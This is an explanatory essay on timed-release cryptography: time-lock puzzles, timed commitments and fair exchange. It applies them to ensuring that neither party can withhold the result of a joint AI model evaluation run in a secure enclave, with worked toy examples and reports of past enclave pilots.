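# Timed-release encryption and the automatic disclosure of AI evaluation results

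## How a party can withhold the result of a joint evaluation

Timed-release encryption keeps information unreadable until a set time, after which its recipients can read it even without its owner's help. It could be useful when parties that do not trust each other test AI models. Two companies or two governments can already test a model together inside sealed hardware, so that the model's owner never sees the test questions and the tester never gets a copy of the model. This protects both sides' secrets but does not ensure that both sides get the result, and a side that expects to be embarrassed may be able to stop the result from leaving the hardware.

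Sealed hardware is useful in a joint evaluation because the model's owner and the evaluator both have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define two sets of information for each side: what it wants to keep private (P) and what it requires from the other (R). A mutual privacy problem exists when the owner's P overlaps with the evaluator's R and the evaluator's P overlaps with the owner's R. The owner guards the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, because anyone who had them could run a copy. It may also guard the model's design and how its safeguards work. The evaluator guards its questions because the score becomes much less meaningful if they enter the model's training data, and because questions about cyberattacks may themselves contain dangerous information.

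### The running example

Suppose that State A has trained a powerful model, and State B has written a secret test of how well such a model can break into computer networks. They agree to run the test inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The computer stands in State A's data centre. That makes State A the host: it runs the machine and can cut its power or its network. State A loads the model, State B loads the test, and the enclave computes a one-page result. Both states have agreed that the page will stay unreadable to everyone for 30 days and that both will be able to read it after that. (The reason for the wait hardly matters. Perhaps a round of negotiations ends on day 29, and neither side wants a score landing in the middle of it.)

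Encryption uses a key, in practice a long random number, to turn readable text into ciphertext, which cannot be read without the key. Some schemes pair a private key, which its owner never shares, with a public key, which anyone may have. The owner can sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, so two people can check whether their files match by comparing hashes.

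A hash function can be used to build a commitment, a value that its maker cannot change and that others cannot read until the maker opens it. To commit to a message m, State A picks a long random number r, computes c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function, and gives c to State B. To open the commitment, State A sends m and r, and State B recomputes the hash. State A cannot substitute another message, because it would need a second pair with the same hash. The random number prevents State B from guessing m. If m were a score from 0 to 100 and State A hashed it without r, State B could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

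An enclave's chip derives a private key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so that an outsider can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, with keys that exist only in that protected memory. A host that opens the case and reads the memory chips therefore finds ciphertext. If the host cuts the power, nobody, including the host, can decrypt what remains unless the enclave had already sent a copy or a key elsewhere.

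Secrecy from the host does not protect State B's test if the program inside the enclave copies it out to State A. State B therefore needs attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software an enclave is running. When the machine starts, each layer of software, beginning with the firmware, hashes the next before handing over control, up to the application, and the chip signs the collected hashes. State B supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the statement, so that State A cannot replay an old one. State B then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those it gets by building the published source code itself. It sends the test only if the signature is valid and the hashes match, and encrypts it to a public key that the enclave generated at start-up and that the signed statement also contains.

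The scheme still requires some trust. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a host and a chip manufacturer acting together could break it. Two rival states have more reason than two companies to worry about who has influence over the manufacturer.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the open-source software PySyft, ran a trial joint evaluation in a secure enclave in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial used stand-ins instead of real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's own, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's test. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against mock versions of both, and the two organisations reviewed and signed it. The enclave sent the result to that researcher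 alone and then shut down. Creating, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model, with private prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model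 that has already seen the test prompts to a student who has peeked at the exam and whose perfect score would be worthless.

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues set out, one party first launches the enclave and pays for it. Both parties request the signed hash of the enclave's software from the enclave. Each then uploads its code and its secret asset, and reviews the other's code. The code that runs the model and the code that grades it may also contain trade secrets, so a party may hide portions of its own code if those portions call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. When they submit the code, the parties also choose whether one or both of them will receive the result. The enclave runs the computation only after both parties have approved, then releases the result to whomever they chose.

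Launching the enclave gives a party only one privilege the other lacks, the ability to turn it off. Trask and colleagues mention this in passing, which is reasonable for their purpose because turning off the machine doesn't expose anyone's prompts or weights, but it is a serious weakness for State B.

The live run departed from the plan in a few places. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection because rewriting it with open-source parts was too large a job. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the setup. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI also decrypted and graded the outputs of its run alone, then gave Google a confidential report. AVERI had relied on Google not to turn off the machine during the run. Because the finished result was produced on AVERI's side, outside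 the enclave, Google then had to rely on AVERI to share it.

The pilot was designed to hide prompts from Google and weights from the evaluators, but not to guarantee delivery of the result. This was reasonable between partners who both wanted the demonstration to succeed. However, nothing in the design compels a host to keep the machine running after both approvals, or a sole recipient to share the result. Related work also focuses on confidentiality. For example, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit channel for enclaves to limit how much information an evaluator can extract, which is a separate problem from ensuring that at least one page gets out.

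### What counts as withholding

Withholding means preventing the other party from receiving a result that a joint evaluation has produced or is about to produce. It happens after the withholding party has agreed to the evaluation and the inputs have been submitted. Keeping a result from the public is different. For example, nobody published a score for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but Google and AVERI each had the findings.

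State A may decline the whole exercise or reject State B's code at the approval stage. This is not withholding either, because there is no result to withhold. Cryptography cannot make a state take part, but the refusal is easy to see, and State A refuses without knowing how the test would have gone.

Falsifying the inputs is also different from withholding the result. State A might load a weaker model than the one it uses. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar temptation for companies to give evaluators one version of a model and customers another. State B might load a test with a rigged answer key. In both cases the result would be wrong, and a timed release would still disclose it on schedule.

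Delay is harder to distinguish from withholding. If State A takes its machine offline and the page reaches State B a week late, the page has only been delayed, but during that week State B cannot tell whether the machine will come back. If it never does, State A has withheld the page.

A host can withhold the page from the other side by destroying it, but then nobody has it, including the host. A fire or a failed disk can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Releasing a key on time cannot restore a ciphertext that no longer exists, so the parties need copies in more than one place to protect against destruction.

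*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) distinguishes two ways a cheating party can abort a joint computation. In an early abort, it stops the computation before learning the output. In a late abort, it sees its own output first and then stops the honest parties from getting theirs. Cryptographers call a computation fair if only the early abort is possible. In a selective abort, which *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (2024) allows in its default definition of security, the cheater sees its own output and then picks which of the honest parties will get nothing. That would matter if, for example, the two states had also promised the page to an international inspectorate.

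A late abort, in which a state withholds the result after reading it, is much worse for evaluations than an early one, in which it must decide blind and so discards good results along with bad. Reading the result first lets the state suppress only those that hurt it, so the results released over a series of evaluations will be misleadingly favorable.

Cryptographers have known since 1986 that, for some functions, two parties who only exchange messages with each other cannot guarantee fairness, meaning that if one party learns the result, the other does too. Roughly, this is because messages travel one at a time, so at some point one party knows more about the output than the other and can stop sending messages. Any general remedy has to use something from outside the exchange.

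### The moments at which each state could act

In the running example, the opportunities to withhold the result come in sequence. The table assumes that State A hosts the enclave. If State B hosted it, the power switch would be listed in State B's column.

| Moment | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Both have approved; the test is running | Can cut the power. Knows its model and its own earlier tests of it, but not State B's questions. | Can stop sending, if part of the test has still to arrive. Knows the questions, but not the model's answers. |
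| The page exists, but only inside the enclave | Can cut the power or block the network. Knows that the run is over and can guess at the outcome. | Has no lever. Knows only what the enclave reports about its progress. |
| The enclave sends a readable page to one state only | As sole recipient, can keep the page after reading it. | As sole recipient, can do the same. |
| The enclave sends out a ciphertext and gives the key to one state | As keyholder, can read the page early and then lose the key. | As keyholder, can do the same. |
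| Day 30 | As keyholder, can refuse to hand the key over, knowing what the page contains. | As keyholder, can do the same. |

In the top two rows, State A formally does not know the result when it cuts the power, so this is an early abort. In practice, State A may have a fair idea of how the model will do on someone else's hacking tests, because it has presumably run its own. If it expects a damaging result, it could stage a power failure without reading the result first.

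State B may also have reason to withhold the result, although State A is the more obvious suspect because, as host, it controls the switch. For example, State B may have spent a year telling its allies that State A's model is dangerous, and then receive a result showing that the model is mediocre at hacking. If State B is the only recipient, as the evaluator was in AVERI's run, it can withhold that result without touching any hardware.

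### Why an ordinary commitment does not help

Suppose the enclave gives the page to State A, which immediately sends State B a commitment to it, c = H(page, r), and promises to open the commitment on day 30. State A can no longer alter the page, but it can send nothing on day 30, and State B cannot recover any of the page from the commitment. State B may take the silence as an admission, and may well be right, but State A can always blame a corrupted file or a security review. Even if the silence is an admission, it does not tell State B what the test found. The commitment alone also gives State B no evidence that State A committed to the real page rather than a blank one.

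Ordinary encryption leaves disclosure of the result under the control of whoever holds the key. If State A holds it, State A can decide on day 30 whether to release the result. If State B has both the key and the ciphertext, it can read the result on day one. Splitting the key between the two states is worse in one respect, because either can then block the disclosure after agreeing to the evaluation.

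What is missing is a way to open the thing without its maker. In 2000 Boneh and Naor, in *Timed Commitments*, introduced a commitment with a forced opening, in which the receiver recovers the value by its own effort if the committer will not cooperate. Automatic disclosure of an evaluation result needs that and somewhat more. It has to have four properties together:

1. **Unreadable before the date.** Until day 30 neither state can read the page, however much it wants to and however many computers it owns.
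2. **Readable after the date.** From day 30 both states can read it, at a cost they can afford.
3. **Known to contain the real result.** State B can check on day one that the ciphertext in its hands holds the page that the enclave computed. If it finds out only on day 30 that it has been guarding random digits, it has lost a month and perhaps the evaluation.
4. **Not cancellable by one party.** No single state can prevent the opening, by refusing, by deleting its own copy or by switching off its own machines.

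A scheme can make the page readable after a set date without preventing a party from cancelling the release. For example, a server in State A's capital may be set to post the key on day 30, but State A can cancel the release by unplugging the server. Two kinds of scheme try to prevent this. One makes the decryption itself take about a month of computing, typically by repeatedly squaring a number. The other leaves the key with outside trustees, who publish it on the day.

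Attestation can prove what the ciphertext contains if the approved software encrypts the page inside the enclave and signs the ciphertext before sending it out. But this doesn't help State B if State A cuts the power before the ciphertext leaves the building, so the order in which the messages go out matters a great deal.

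## Time-lock puzzles

Both kinds of scheme are older than secure enclaves. On 10 February 1993 Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, posted a proposal for sending encrypted messages into the future to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. May (1993), in *Timed-Release Crypto*, was thinking partly of people who plan to be frozen at death and want to leave money for their own revival. The sender would publish the encrypted message, split its key into pieces and pay independent agents to hold them. May ruled out schemes in which the sender keeps the key, since that is ordinary secrecy. In his simplest version, members of the list would each get a dollar to keep a piece for a month and then post it, and any five of the eight pieces could rebuild the key. May (1995) later described the proposal as more conceptual than practical.

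Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, worked out May's approach in more detail and added a second one that needs no agents. Their time-lock puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a chosen number of computing steps that must be done one after another. The solution is the key to the message. If State B holds a puzzle that takes 30 days to solve, the release does not depend on a trustee keeping a promise, and State A cannot call it off.

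### Why a short key does not work

The obvious way to build such a puzzle is to encrypt the page with a key short enough to guess. If a computer tries S keys per second and the page should stay secret for T seconds, the maker picks a key of about log2(2ST) bits and deletes it after encrypting the page. The formula includes a factor of 2 because a search finds the key, on average, after trying half the possible keys. At a million keys per second, a 30-day lock needs a key of about 42 bits.

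This fails because many machines can share the search. State A could give each of a thousand computers a thousandth of the possible keys, and a 30-day search would take about 43 minutes.

The duration is also random. If the average is 30 days, the search can take up to 60, with a one-in-twenty chance of ending within three. The online survey *Time-lock encryption* describes a partial remedy, which is to lock the page with a hundred short keys that must all be found. The total time then varies much less, but a thousand computers still finish about a thousand times faster than one.

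### The squaring puzzle

Rivest and colleagues needed a calculation in which each step requires the result of the step before, so that extra computers would have nothing to do. They chose sequential squaring, which means squaring a number repeatedly modulo a large composite n. ("Modulo n", or "mod n", means keeping only the remainder after division by n.) The maker of the puzzle proceeds as follows:

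1. Choose two large secret primes, p and q, and multiply them to get n = pq. Also compute φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), pronounced "phi of n".
2. Set the number of squarings, t = TS, where T is the desired delay in seconds and S is the number of squarings mod n that the solver can do per second.
3. Encrypt the message with a random key K that is too long for anyone to guess.
4. Pick a random number a between 1 and n, compute b = a^(2^t) mod n, and mask the key by adding b to it: C = K + b mod n.
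5. Publish n, a, t, C and the encrypted message, and erase everything else, above all p and q.

The solver has to find b to subtract it from C. Squaring a once gives a^2, squaring twice gives a^4, and after t squarings the exponent is 2^t. A second computer cannot begin the hundredth squaring until the first has finished the ninety-ninth. Engineers can split the work of a single squaring across several circuits, but Rivest and colleagues expected only a small gain from this.

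The puzzle's maker needs a shortcut, because otherwise locking something up for a month would take a month of computing. Euler's theorem provides one. If a shares no factor with n, then a^φ(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, so adding or removing multiples of φ(n) in the exponent doesn't change the result mod n. The maker, who knows φ(n), can therefore replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder, e = 2^t mod φ(n), and compute a^e mod n. Both calculations are short. The solver would need φ(n) to do the same, and computing φ(n) from n is as hard as factoring n.

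In the running example, T is 2,592,000 seconds. If the solver's machine performs a million squarings per second (a round number for illustration), t is about 2.6 trillion. With an n of 2,048 bits, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications, which the same machine can do in milliseconds. *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* (Mohammed, Abadi and Mahdi, 2026) reports a similar disparity for a much shorter delay, estimating that a puzzle meant to last at least 90 seconds takes 0.05 milliseconds to generate.

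### A puzzle small enough to do by hand

Take p = 11 and q = 23, so that n = 253 and φ(n) = 10 × 22 = 220. Let a = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts from 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 253 each time:

| Squaring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 4 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 236 | 36 | 31 | 202 | 71 |

The third result is 3 because 16 × 16 = 256, which is 3 more than 253. The tenth result, 71, is the mask b.

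The maker knows that φ(n) = 220, so the maker can first reduce the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, to its remainder after division by 220. That remainder is 144, which leaves only 2^144 mod 253 to compute. Since 144 = 128 + 16, the maker can multiply two results from the table, the seventh (2^128, which gives 36) and the fourth (2^16, which gives 9). Their product is 324, which leaves remainder 71 after division by 253.

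If the key K is 100, the maker publishes C = 100 + 71 = 171. After computing 71 by the slow method, the solver subtracts it from C and gets 100.

The shortcut saves little work with only ten squarings, but it saves more as t grows because the reduced exponent never exceeds 219. For t = 1,000,000 the exponent is 56, and the maker can find that 2^56 mod 253 is 163 with five squarings and two further multiplications. The toy puzzle is insecure at that length because anyone can factor 253. The sequence of squares also repeats (the twenty-first result is 4 again), so a solver could stop early and work out the millionth result. With large random primes, the cycle is almost certainly far too long to exploit.

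In a joint evaluation, the enclave should make the puzzle, because anyone who keeps p and q can open it immediately. The enclave should generate p and q in its protected memory and erase them there.

### What a solver must not be able to do

Saying that the puzzle "takes t steps" leaves some things open. A solver might have a million processors, or might learn something useful about the page without recovering all of it. Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings*, give a standard definition that covers both. It has two algorithms and a security parameter λ, which sets the size of the numbers involved:

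- **Generation** takes a difficulty t and a solution s and produces a puzzle Z, in time polynomial in λ and the logarithm of t. Doubling the delay therefore adds very little to the maker's work.
- **Solving** takes Z and returns s, in time t multiplied by a polynomial in λ.
- **Security** concerns an attacker who knows two possible solutions, s0 and s1, and receives a puzzle containing one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The attacker may use any polynomial number of processors, but its parallel running time (the longest chain of steps that must follow one another) is at most t^ε, for some fixed ε below 1. It must do no better than guessing, apart from an advantage that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in λ.

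Using two known solutions makes the test stricter. State A may already be sure that the page contains either "pass" or "fail", so a puzzle that leaked just enough to tell them apart would be useless.

The exponent ε allows attackers a larger speedup than it seems to. For t = 2.6 trillion and ε = 0.9, t^ε is about 150 billion, roughly a seventeenth of t. Strictly, definitions of this sort describe growth as t increases and don't apply to any single t. If this one were applied to a 30-day puzzle anyway, it would guarantee less than two days of secrecy. People who use squaring in practice rely on the stronger belief that nobody can save more than a small fraction of the t squarings.

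A state could also do the computation in advance. Rivest and colleagues suggested that a could be 2 every time, which is reasonable if each puzzle has a new n. But if the two states publish one n for a whole series of evaluations and always use a = 2 and the same t, State A could do the squarings before the first test and would then know the mask for every puzzle in the series. Katz, Loss and Xu (2020), in *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, therefore split the attack into two phases. The attacker first gets n and may prepare for a long time, and only then gets a random starting number and has to produce the answer in fewer than t steps. Mohammed and colleagues use a similar two-stage attacker. If a puzzle is secure against such an attacker and the enclave picks a fresh random a every time, preparation doesn't help much.

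Nobody has proved unconditionally that squaring meets this requirement. Katz and colleagues proved it for attackers who may run any number of processors but can make new numbers only by multiplying or inverting ones they already have. Each round of multiplication can at most double the largest exponent, so after t − 1 rounds an attacker who started from a has reached a^x with x no greater than 2^(t−1). If a^x equals a^(2^t) mod n, then 2^t − x is a non-zero multiple of the number of distinct powers of a modulo n, and such a multiple is enough to factor n. For these attackers, saving even one step is therefore as hard as factoring n.

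This is good evidence that rearranging the multiplications won't help, but it doesn't rule out a method that works on the digits of the numbers in some other way. Katz and colleagues also could not extend the proof to an attacker who only has to distinguish the answer from a random number, which is the ability that matters when the answer is used as a mask.

### Why a hash function is not enough

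Squaring relies on special mathematical structure, and if someone finds a fast way to factor, every puzzle based on squaring opens at once. Hash functions have much less structure to attack, and they are easy to chain. A computer hashes a random number, hashes the result, and continues for a month. The final hash is the key. Nobody can skip ahead, so the maker also has to spend a month producing the key.

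Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan proved in *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model* (2011) that no puzzle design can fix this problem as long as the hash function is the only source of difficulty. They modeled the hash function as a "random oracle", an ideal random function that gives an unpredictable answer to each new question and the same answer whenever a question is repeated. They measured time only in rounds of questions. An attacker may ask many questions in one round but must choose them all before seeing any of the answers.

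Suppose the maker asks the function n questions (this n is not the modulus), and the honest solver asks m questions one after another, where m is much larger than n. The attacker runs the honest solver's program but makes up random answers instead of consulting the function. When the program finishes, the attacker sends all of the program's questions to the real function in a single round and records the answers. It then runs the program again, using the recorded answers where it has them and making up the rest, and keeps repeating this process.

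A made-up answer can cause an error only if the maker asked the same question when building the puzzle, because the answer to any other question is random to the solver anyway. Whenever a run goes wrong, the attacker learns the true answer to at least one more of the maker's n questions, so at most n runs can go wrong. If the attacker stops after a randomly chosen one of n/ε runs, the chance that it stops on a bad run is at most ε. For example, if the maker asks 10 questions and the solver asks a million, 100 runs are enough for the attacker to come within 10 percentage points of the honest solver's success rate.

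The attack might be slow on a real computer, because inventing answers and rerunning the program take time that the model does not include. The theorem rules out any proof of delay that relies only on the hash function's unpredictability, so a proof needs some further assumption, such as the one about squaring.

Mahmoody and colleagues also built the best puzzle their theorem allows. The maker chooses a series of random numbers and publishes the first, followed by each later number masked with the hash of the one before it. The maker knows all the numbers and can compute the hashes in parallel, while the solver has to uncover the numbers in order. Each link can be a long chain of hashes, which keeps the puzzle short. To lock a page for 30 days, an enclave could run 720 processor cores for an hour each, assuming they hash as fast as the solver's machine. That is much more work than a few milliseconds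 of computing, but a government could afford it, and the puzzle would survive a breakthrough in factoring.

### Quantum puzzles

The 2011 paper left open what happens if the honest parties have quantum computers. In 2023, Afshar and colleagues showed that the impossibility still holds for puzzles made of classical data if the maker makes only classical queries to the hash function, even when the honest solver can make quantum ones. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Ananth and Lin, September 2026) avoids this impossibility by making the puzzle itself a quantum state. The 2011 attack has to run the solver on the same puzzle many times, which would require copying the puzzle, and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied.

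The puzzle's maker encodes a random string x in a row of qubits, using one of N secret settings, and publishes a single hash of x and the setting. N is roughly the square of T, the intended delay measured in rounds of questions. A solver who guesses the wrong setting gets scrambled data that fails the hash check, but can undo the step almost perfectly and try another. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds the right setting in about √N, or T, rounds. If the data were ordinary, p processors could each test a different setting and have a p in N chance of success in one round, but with a single quantum copy they do barely better than one processor. The full scheme combines many such pieces to hide one bit, and the maker needs only one round of questions. Ananth and Lin began with a slower construction of their own, and ChatGPT proposed the approach that made generation fast.

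This settles the theoretical question, but the two states can't use it yet. State B would have to keep fragile qubits intact while working on them for a month, without a backup. The proof covers only an attacker with one copy of the puzzle, so the enclave would have to make a new puzzle for each recipient. An enclave on an ordinary chip can't prepare qubits.

### Puzzles from other assumptions

Quantum computers are a more pressing threat to the squaring puzzle, because a large enough one could factor n and take the maker's shortcut. Almost all efficient timed cryptography relies on squaring, and Lai and Malavolta (2024) call this reliance a single point of failure. They point out that the assumption that solvers have no shortcut is false against quantum attackers.

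Bitansky and colleagues had already shown that a puzzle's delay need not depend on one particular calculation. They start with a program that idles for t steps and then outputs the solution, and they wrap it in a randomized encoding, which lets anyone run the program but hides everything about it except the output. If an attacker could tell early which of two solutions such a puzzle contains, the same attack could answer any yes-or-no problem that needs t steps early. One would write a program that solves the problem and outputs one solution for "yes" and the other for "no", encode it, and have the attacker identify the solution. So the puzzle is secure if, for each t, there is some problem solvable in t steps that parallel computers cannot greatly speed up. Time-lock puzzles could not exist without such problems anyway. The compact encodings in the construction depend on indistinguishability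 obfuscation, a very powerful way of hiding how a program works that remains too slow for practical use.

A more practical alternative uses lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions and which many cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. Lai and Malavolta proposed a lattice-based calculation that seems to require one step after another, but a puzzle built directly from it would take as much work to make as to solve. *Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices* (Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang, 2025) reduced the maker's work. According to Ananth and Lin, the maker's time grows with the square root of the delay, so a puzzle that takes 2.6 trillion steps to solve would take on the order of 1.6 million to make, before overheads. If the parties first do a single, computationally heavy setup, each later puzzle takes much less work still. However, the assumption that the calculation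 must be sequential is new, and cryptographers have studied it far less than squaring.

### Work is not the same as time

All of these puzzles guarantee a minimum amount of work, but the time it will take can only be estimated, because it depends on how fast the solver works. Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026) say in *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* that "step-lock" would be a more accurate name. In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years, but a lone programmer solved it in 2019, and a team with specialised hardware solved it soon afterwards.

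Sayadi and colleagues propose to tie the work to one particular chip, whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce. The puzzle's maker sends the chip a random input and records the response, and the solver has to try inputs on the same chip until it finds the right one. Brute-force search becomes usable again because only that chip can run it, at a speed fixed by its circuits, and combining many small searches makes the total time more predictable. But State B would need the chip. If State A kept it, State A could refuse to run it, which would restore the veto that the puzzle was meant to remove. Designing chips that attackers cannot imitate with machine learning also remains an open problem.

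Even with a perfect estimate of speed, an ordinary puzzle would not open on a set date. Suppose State B receives the puzzle on day one, but its ministry takes until day 20 to approve the computer. If the machine runs at exactly the expected speed, State B will read the page on day 50, while State A may have started on day one and read the page on day 30. If a new government turns State B's machine off on day 25 to save electricity, State B will never read the page, even though the puzzle is sound and State A has done nothing wrong.

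State B can reduce the ordinary risks. It can save the latest result regularly, so that a power failure wipes out hours of work instead of weeks. A calculation error would spoil every later step. To catch errors, Shamir suggested squaring modulo c × n, where c is a small prime. Because φ(c) is c − 1, the solver can use the maker's shortcut to find the correct remainder mod c at any point and compare it with the running result. Not everyone has to solve the puzzle. In the scheme of Mohammed and colleagues, one solver publishes the solution and others check it against a commitment that the maker issued with the puzzle.

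Someone has to keep a computer working on a time-lock puzzle until it is solved. Rivest and colleagues acknowledged this in 1996 and thought puzzles might be best suited to delays of under about a month. They recommended trusted agents for releases that need precise timing.

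## Timed commitments

Someone who receives a time-lock puzzle cannot tell whether it contains anything until they have solved it. Suppose that State A, rather than the enclave, makes the puzzle and masks the key with a random number instead of the result of the squarings. State B computes for 30 days, subtracts its result from the masked key, and gets a key that decrypts nothing. Boneh and Naor noted that Rivest and colleagues had provided no way to check that a puzzle would open in the promised time. A timed commitment provides such a check, because its maker has to prove in advance that forcing it open will work.

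### What a timed commitment guarantees

A (T, t, ε) timed commitment has three phases:

- **Commit.** State A and State B exchange messages, and State B ends up with a commitment to some string of bits.
- **Open.** State A later reveals the string, and State B checks that it is the committed one.
- **Forced open.** If State A refuses to open the commitment, State B runs an algorithm that outputs the string, and a proof that it is the right one, in time T at most.

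State A must be unable to open the commitment to a different string. By the end of the commit phase, State B must be convinced that forced opening will produce the committed string within time T. Boneh and Naor call this property verifiable recovery. For a time t, shorter than T, the commitment must also prevent anyone from telling the string from random bits with an advantage of more than ε, even if they run any polynomial number of processors in parallel.

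For example, T could be 30 days, t 28 days and ε one in a billion. State B's machine would then finish by day 30, and a government with a warehouse full of computers would learn practically nothing before day 28. The proof from a forced opening, which Boneh and Naor call recovery with proof, lets State B convince an ally of the contents in about a second, so the ally doesn't have to repeat the month of work.

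### The chain of squares

Boneh and Naor's construction uses the same repeated squaring as the time-lock puzzle. State A does the following:

1. It multiplies two secret primes to get N, and picks a random number g.
2. It computes u = g^(2^(2^k)) mod N, the result of squaring g 2^k times. State A knows the primes, so it can use the shortcut.
3. It takes the last bit of each of the numbers that come just before u in the sequence of squares, one for each bit of the message. It flips a message bit wherever the corresponding mask bit is 1, and sends State B the scrambled message along with g and u.
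4. It also sends a chain of values from the sequence: g^2, g^4, g^16, g^256 and so on up to g^(2^(2^k)).

Any scrambled string of the right length unscrambles to exactly one message. State B therefore only needs to check that u is the result of 2^k squarings, and it can use the chain to do this without performing them. Each exponent in the chain is the square of the one before, so 41 links cover 2.2 trillion squarings.

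For each link, State A has to prove that if one value is b = g^x, the next is b' = g^(x²). It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The exponent x is no secret. The secret is the order of g, the smallest positive number q for which g^q leaves remainder 1, because anyone who knew q could take State A's shortcut. The proof for one link goes as follows:

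1. State B picks a random challenge c and sends State A an ordinary commitment to it.
2. State A picks a random number α and sends z = g^α and w = b^α.
3. State B reveals c.
4. State A replies with y = cx + α, reduced modulo q.
5. State B checks that g^y = z × b^c and that b^y = w × b'^c, both modulo N.

In the previous section's toy example, with N = 253 and g = 2, the results after one, two, four and eight squarings were 4, 16, 9 and 31. These form the chain for k = 3. To prove the link from 16 to 9, where x = 4, State A picks α = 7 and sends z = 128 and w = 179. If State B's challenge is 5, State A replies with 5 × 4 + 7 = 27. State B accepts the link because 2^27 and 128 × 16^5 both equal 216 modulo 253, and 16^27 and 179 × 9^5 both equal 190.

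If the link were false, State A could pass only by guessing something about c before choosing z and w. The difficulty of guessing depends on the smallest prime factor of q, so Boneh and Naor have State A build g in a way that ensures q has no prime factors below 128. State A then has about a 1 in 128 chance of cheating successfully in one run, and ten parallel runs reduce this to about 1 in 2^70.

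State B does about two exponentiations per link in each run. The work of checking therefore grows in proportion to k, while the work of forcing the commitment open doubles each time k goes up by one. Boneh and Naor expected k to be between 30 and 50. The times below assume a million squarings per second, as before:

| k | Exponentiations to check | Squarings to force open | Time to force open |
|---|---|---|---|
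| 30 | 600 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 41 | 820 | 2.2 trillion | 25 days |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years |

A thousand exponentiations come to a few million multiplications, which take the same machine a few seconds.

The chain also halves State B's work, because its second-to-last value is the result after 2^(k−1) squarings and State B can start from there. Parties who want the full delay can set k one higher. Boneh and Naor's formal guarantee allows for this by setting t at only a fixed fraction of 2^k squarings. The guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than an ordinary puzzle does, which is that the published values don't help anyone predict later ones.

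### Swapping secrets a little at a time

Boneh and Naor's main use for timed commitments was contract signing, where two parties want each other's signature but neither is willing to sign first. The two states would face the same problem if the enclave gave each state half the key to the page and left them to swap halves on day 30.

The older solution was to swap secrets bit by bit. If both parties are honest, neither is ever more than one bit ahead, so a party left behind needs at most twice as many guesses as the one that quit. *Practical and Provably Secure Release of a Secret and Exchange of Signatures* (Damgård, 1995) added a practical way to check each bit on arrival. Without such a check, a party might give up its whole secret before finding out that the bits it received were worthless.

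However, many machines can share the guessing, just as they can share the search for a short key. Suppose State A stops when it is missing 40 bits of State B's half. At a million guesses per second, one machine needs up to 13 days to find them, but a thousand machines need at most 18 minutes. State B, with one machine and 41 bits missing, needs up to 25 days. Damgård acknowledged that the party with more powerful hardware would finish much sooner, and that this could be serious if a contract takes effect on a certain date.

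In Boneh and Naor's protocol, each party makes its own chain of squares and proves the chain is correct. It then multiplies its signature by a square root of each value in the chain and sends the product. The signature is a square root of the contract's hash, so the other party can check the product by squaring it, but cannot extract the signature without the other roots. The parties then take turns revealing roots, starting with the last one in the chain, which is the hardest to compute. Each root a party receives halves the work it has left. If State A quits when it still has 2^m multiplications to do, State B has received one root fewer and has 2^(m+1) to do.

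Boneh and Naor call this protocol "strongly fair", meaning that if one party quits early, the other can recover the signature in about twice the computing time that the quitter needs, however many machines the quitter has. The machines must run at about the same speed, because a faster processor still helps. If State A quits with six days of squaring left, State B has about 13, so State A can have the signature about a week before State B. The formal definition also requires that a half-finished exchange be worthless as evidence. State B could not use it to show an ally that State A was about to sign, unless someone first did the long computation.

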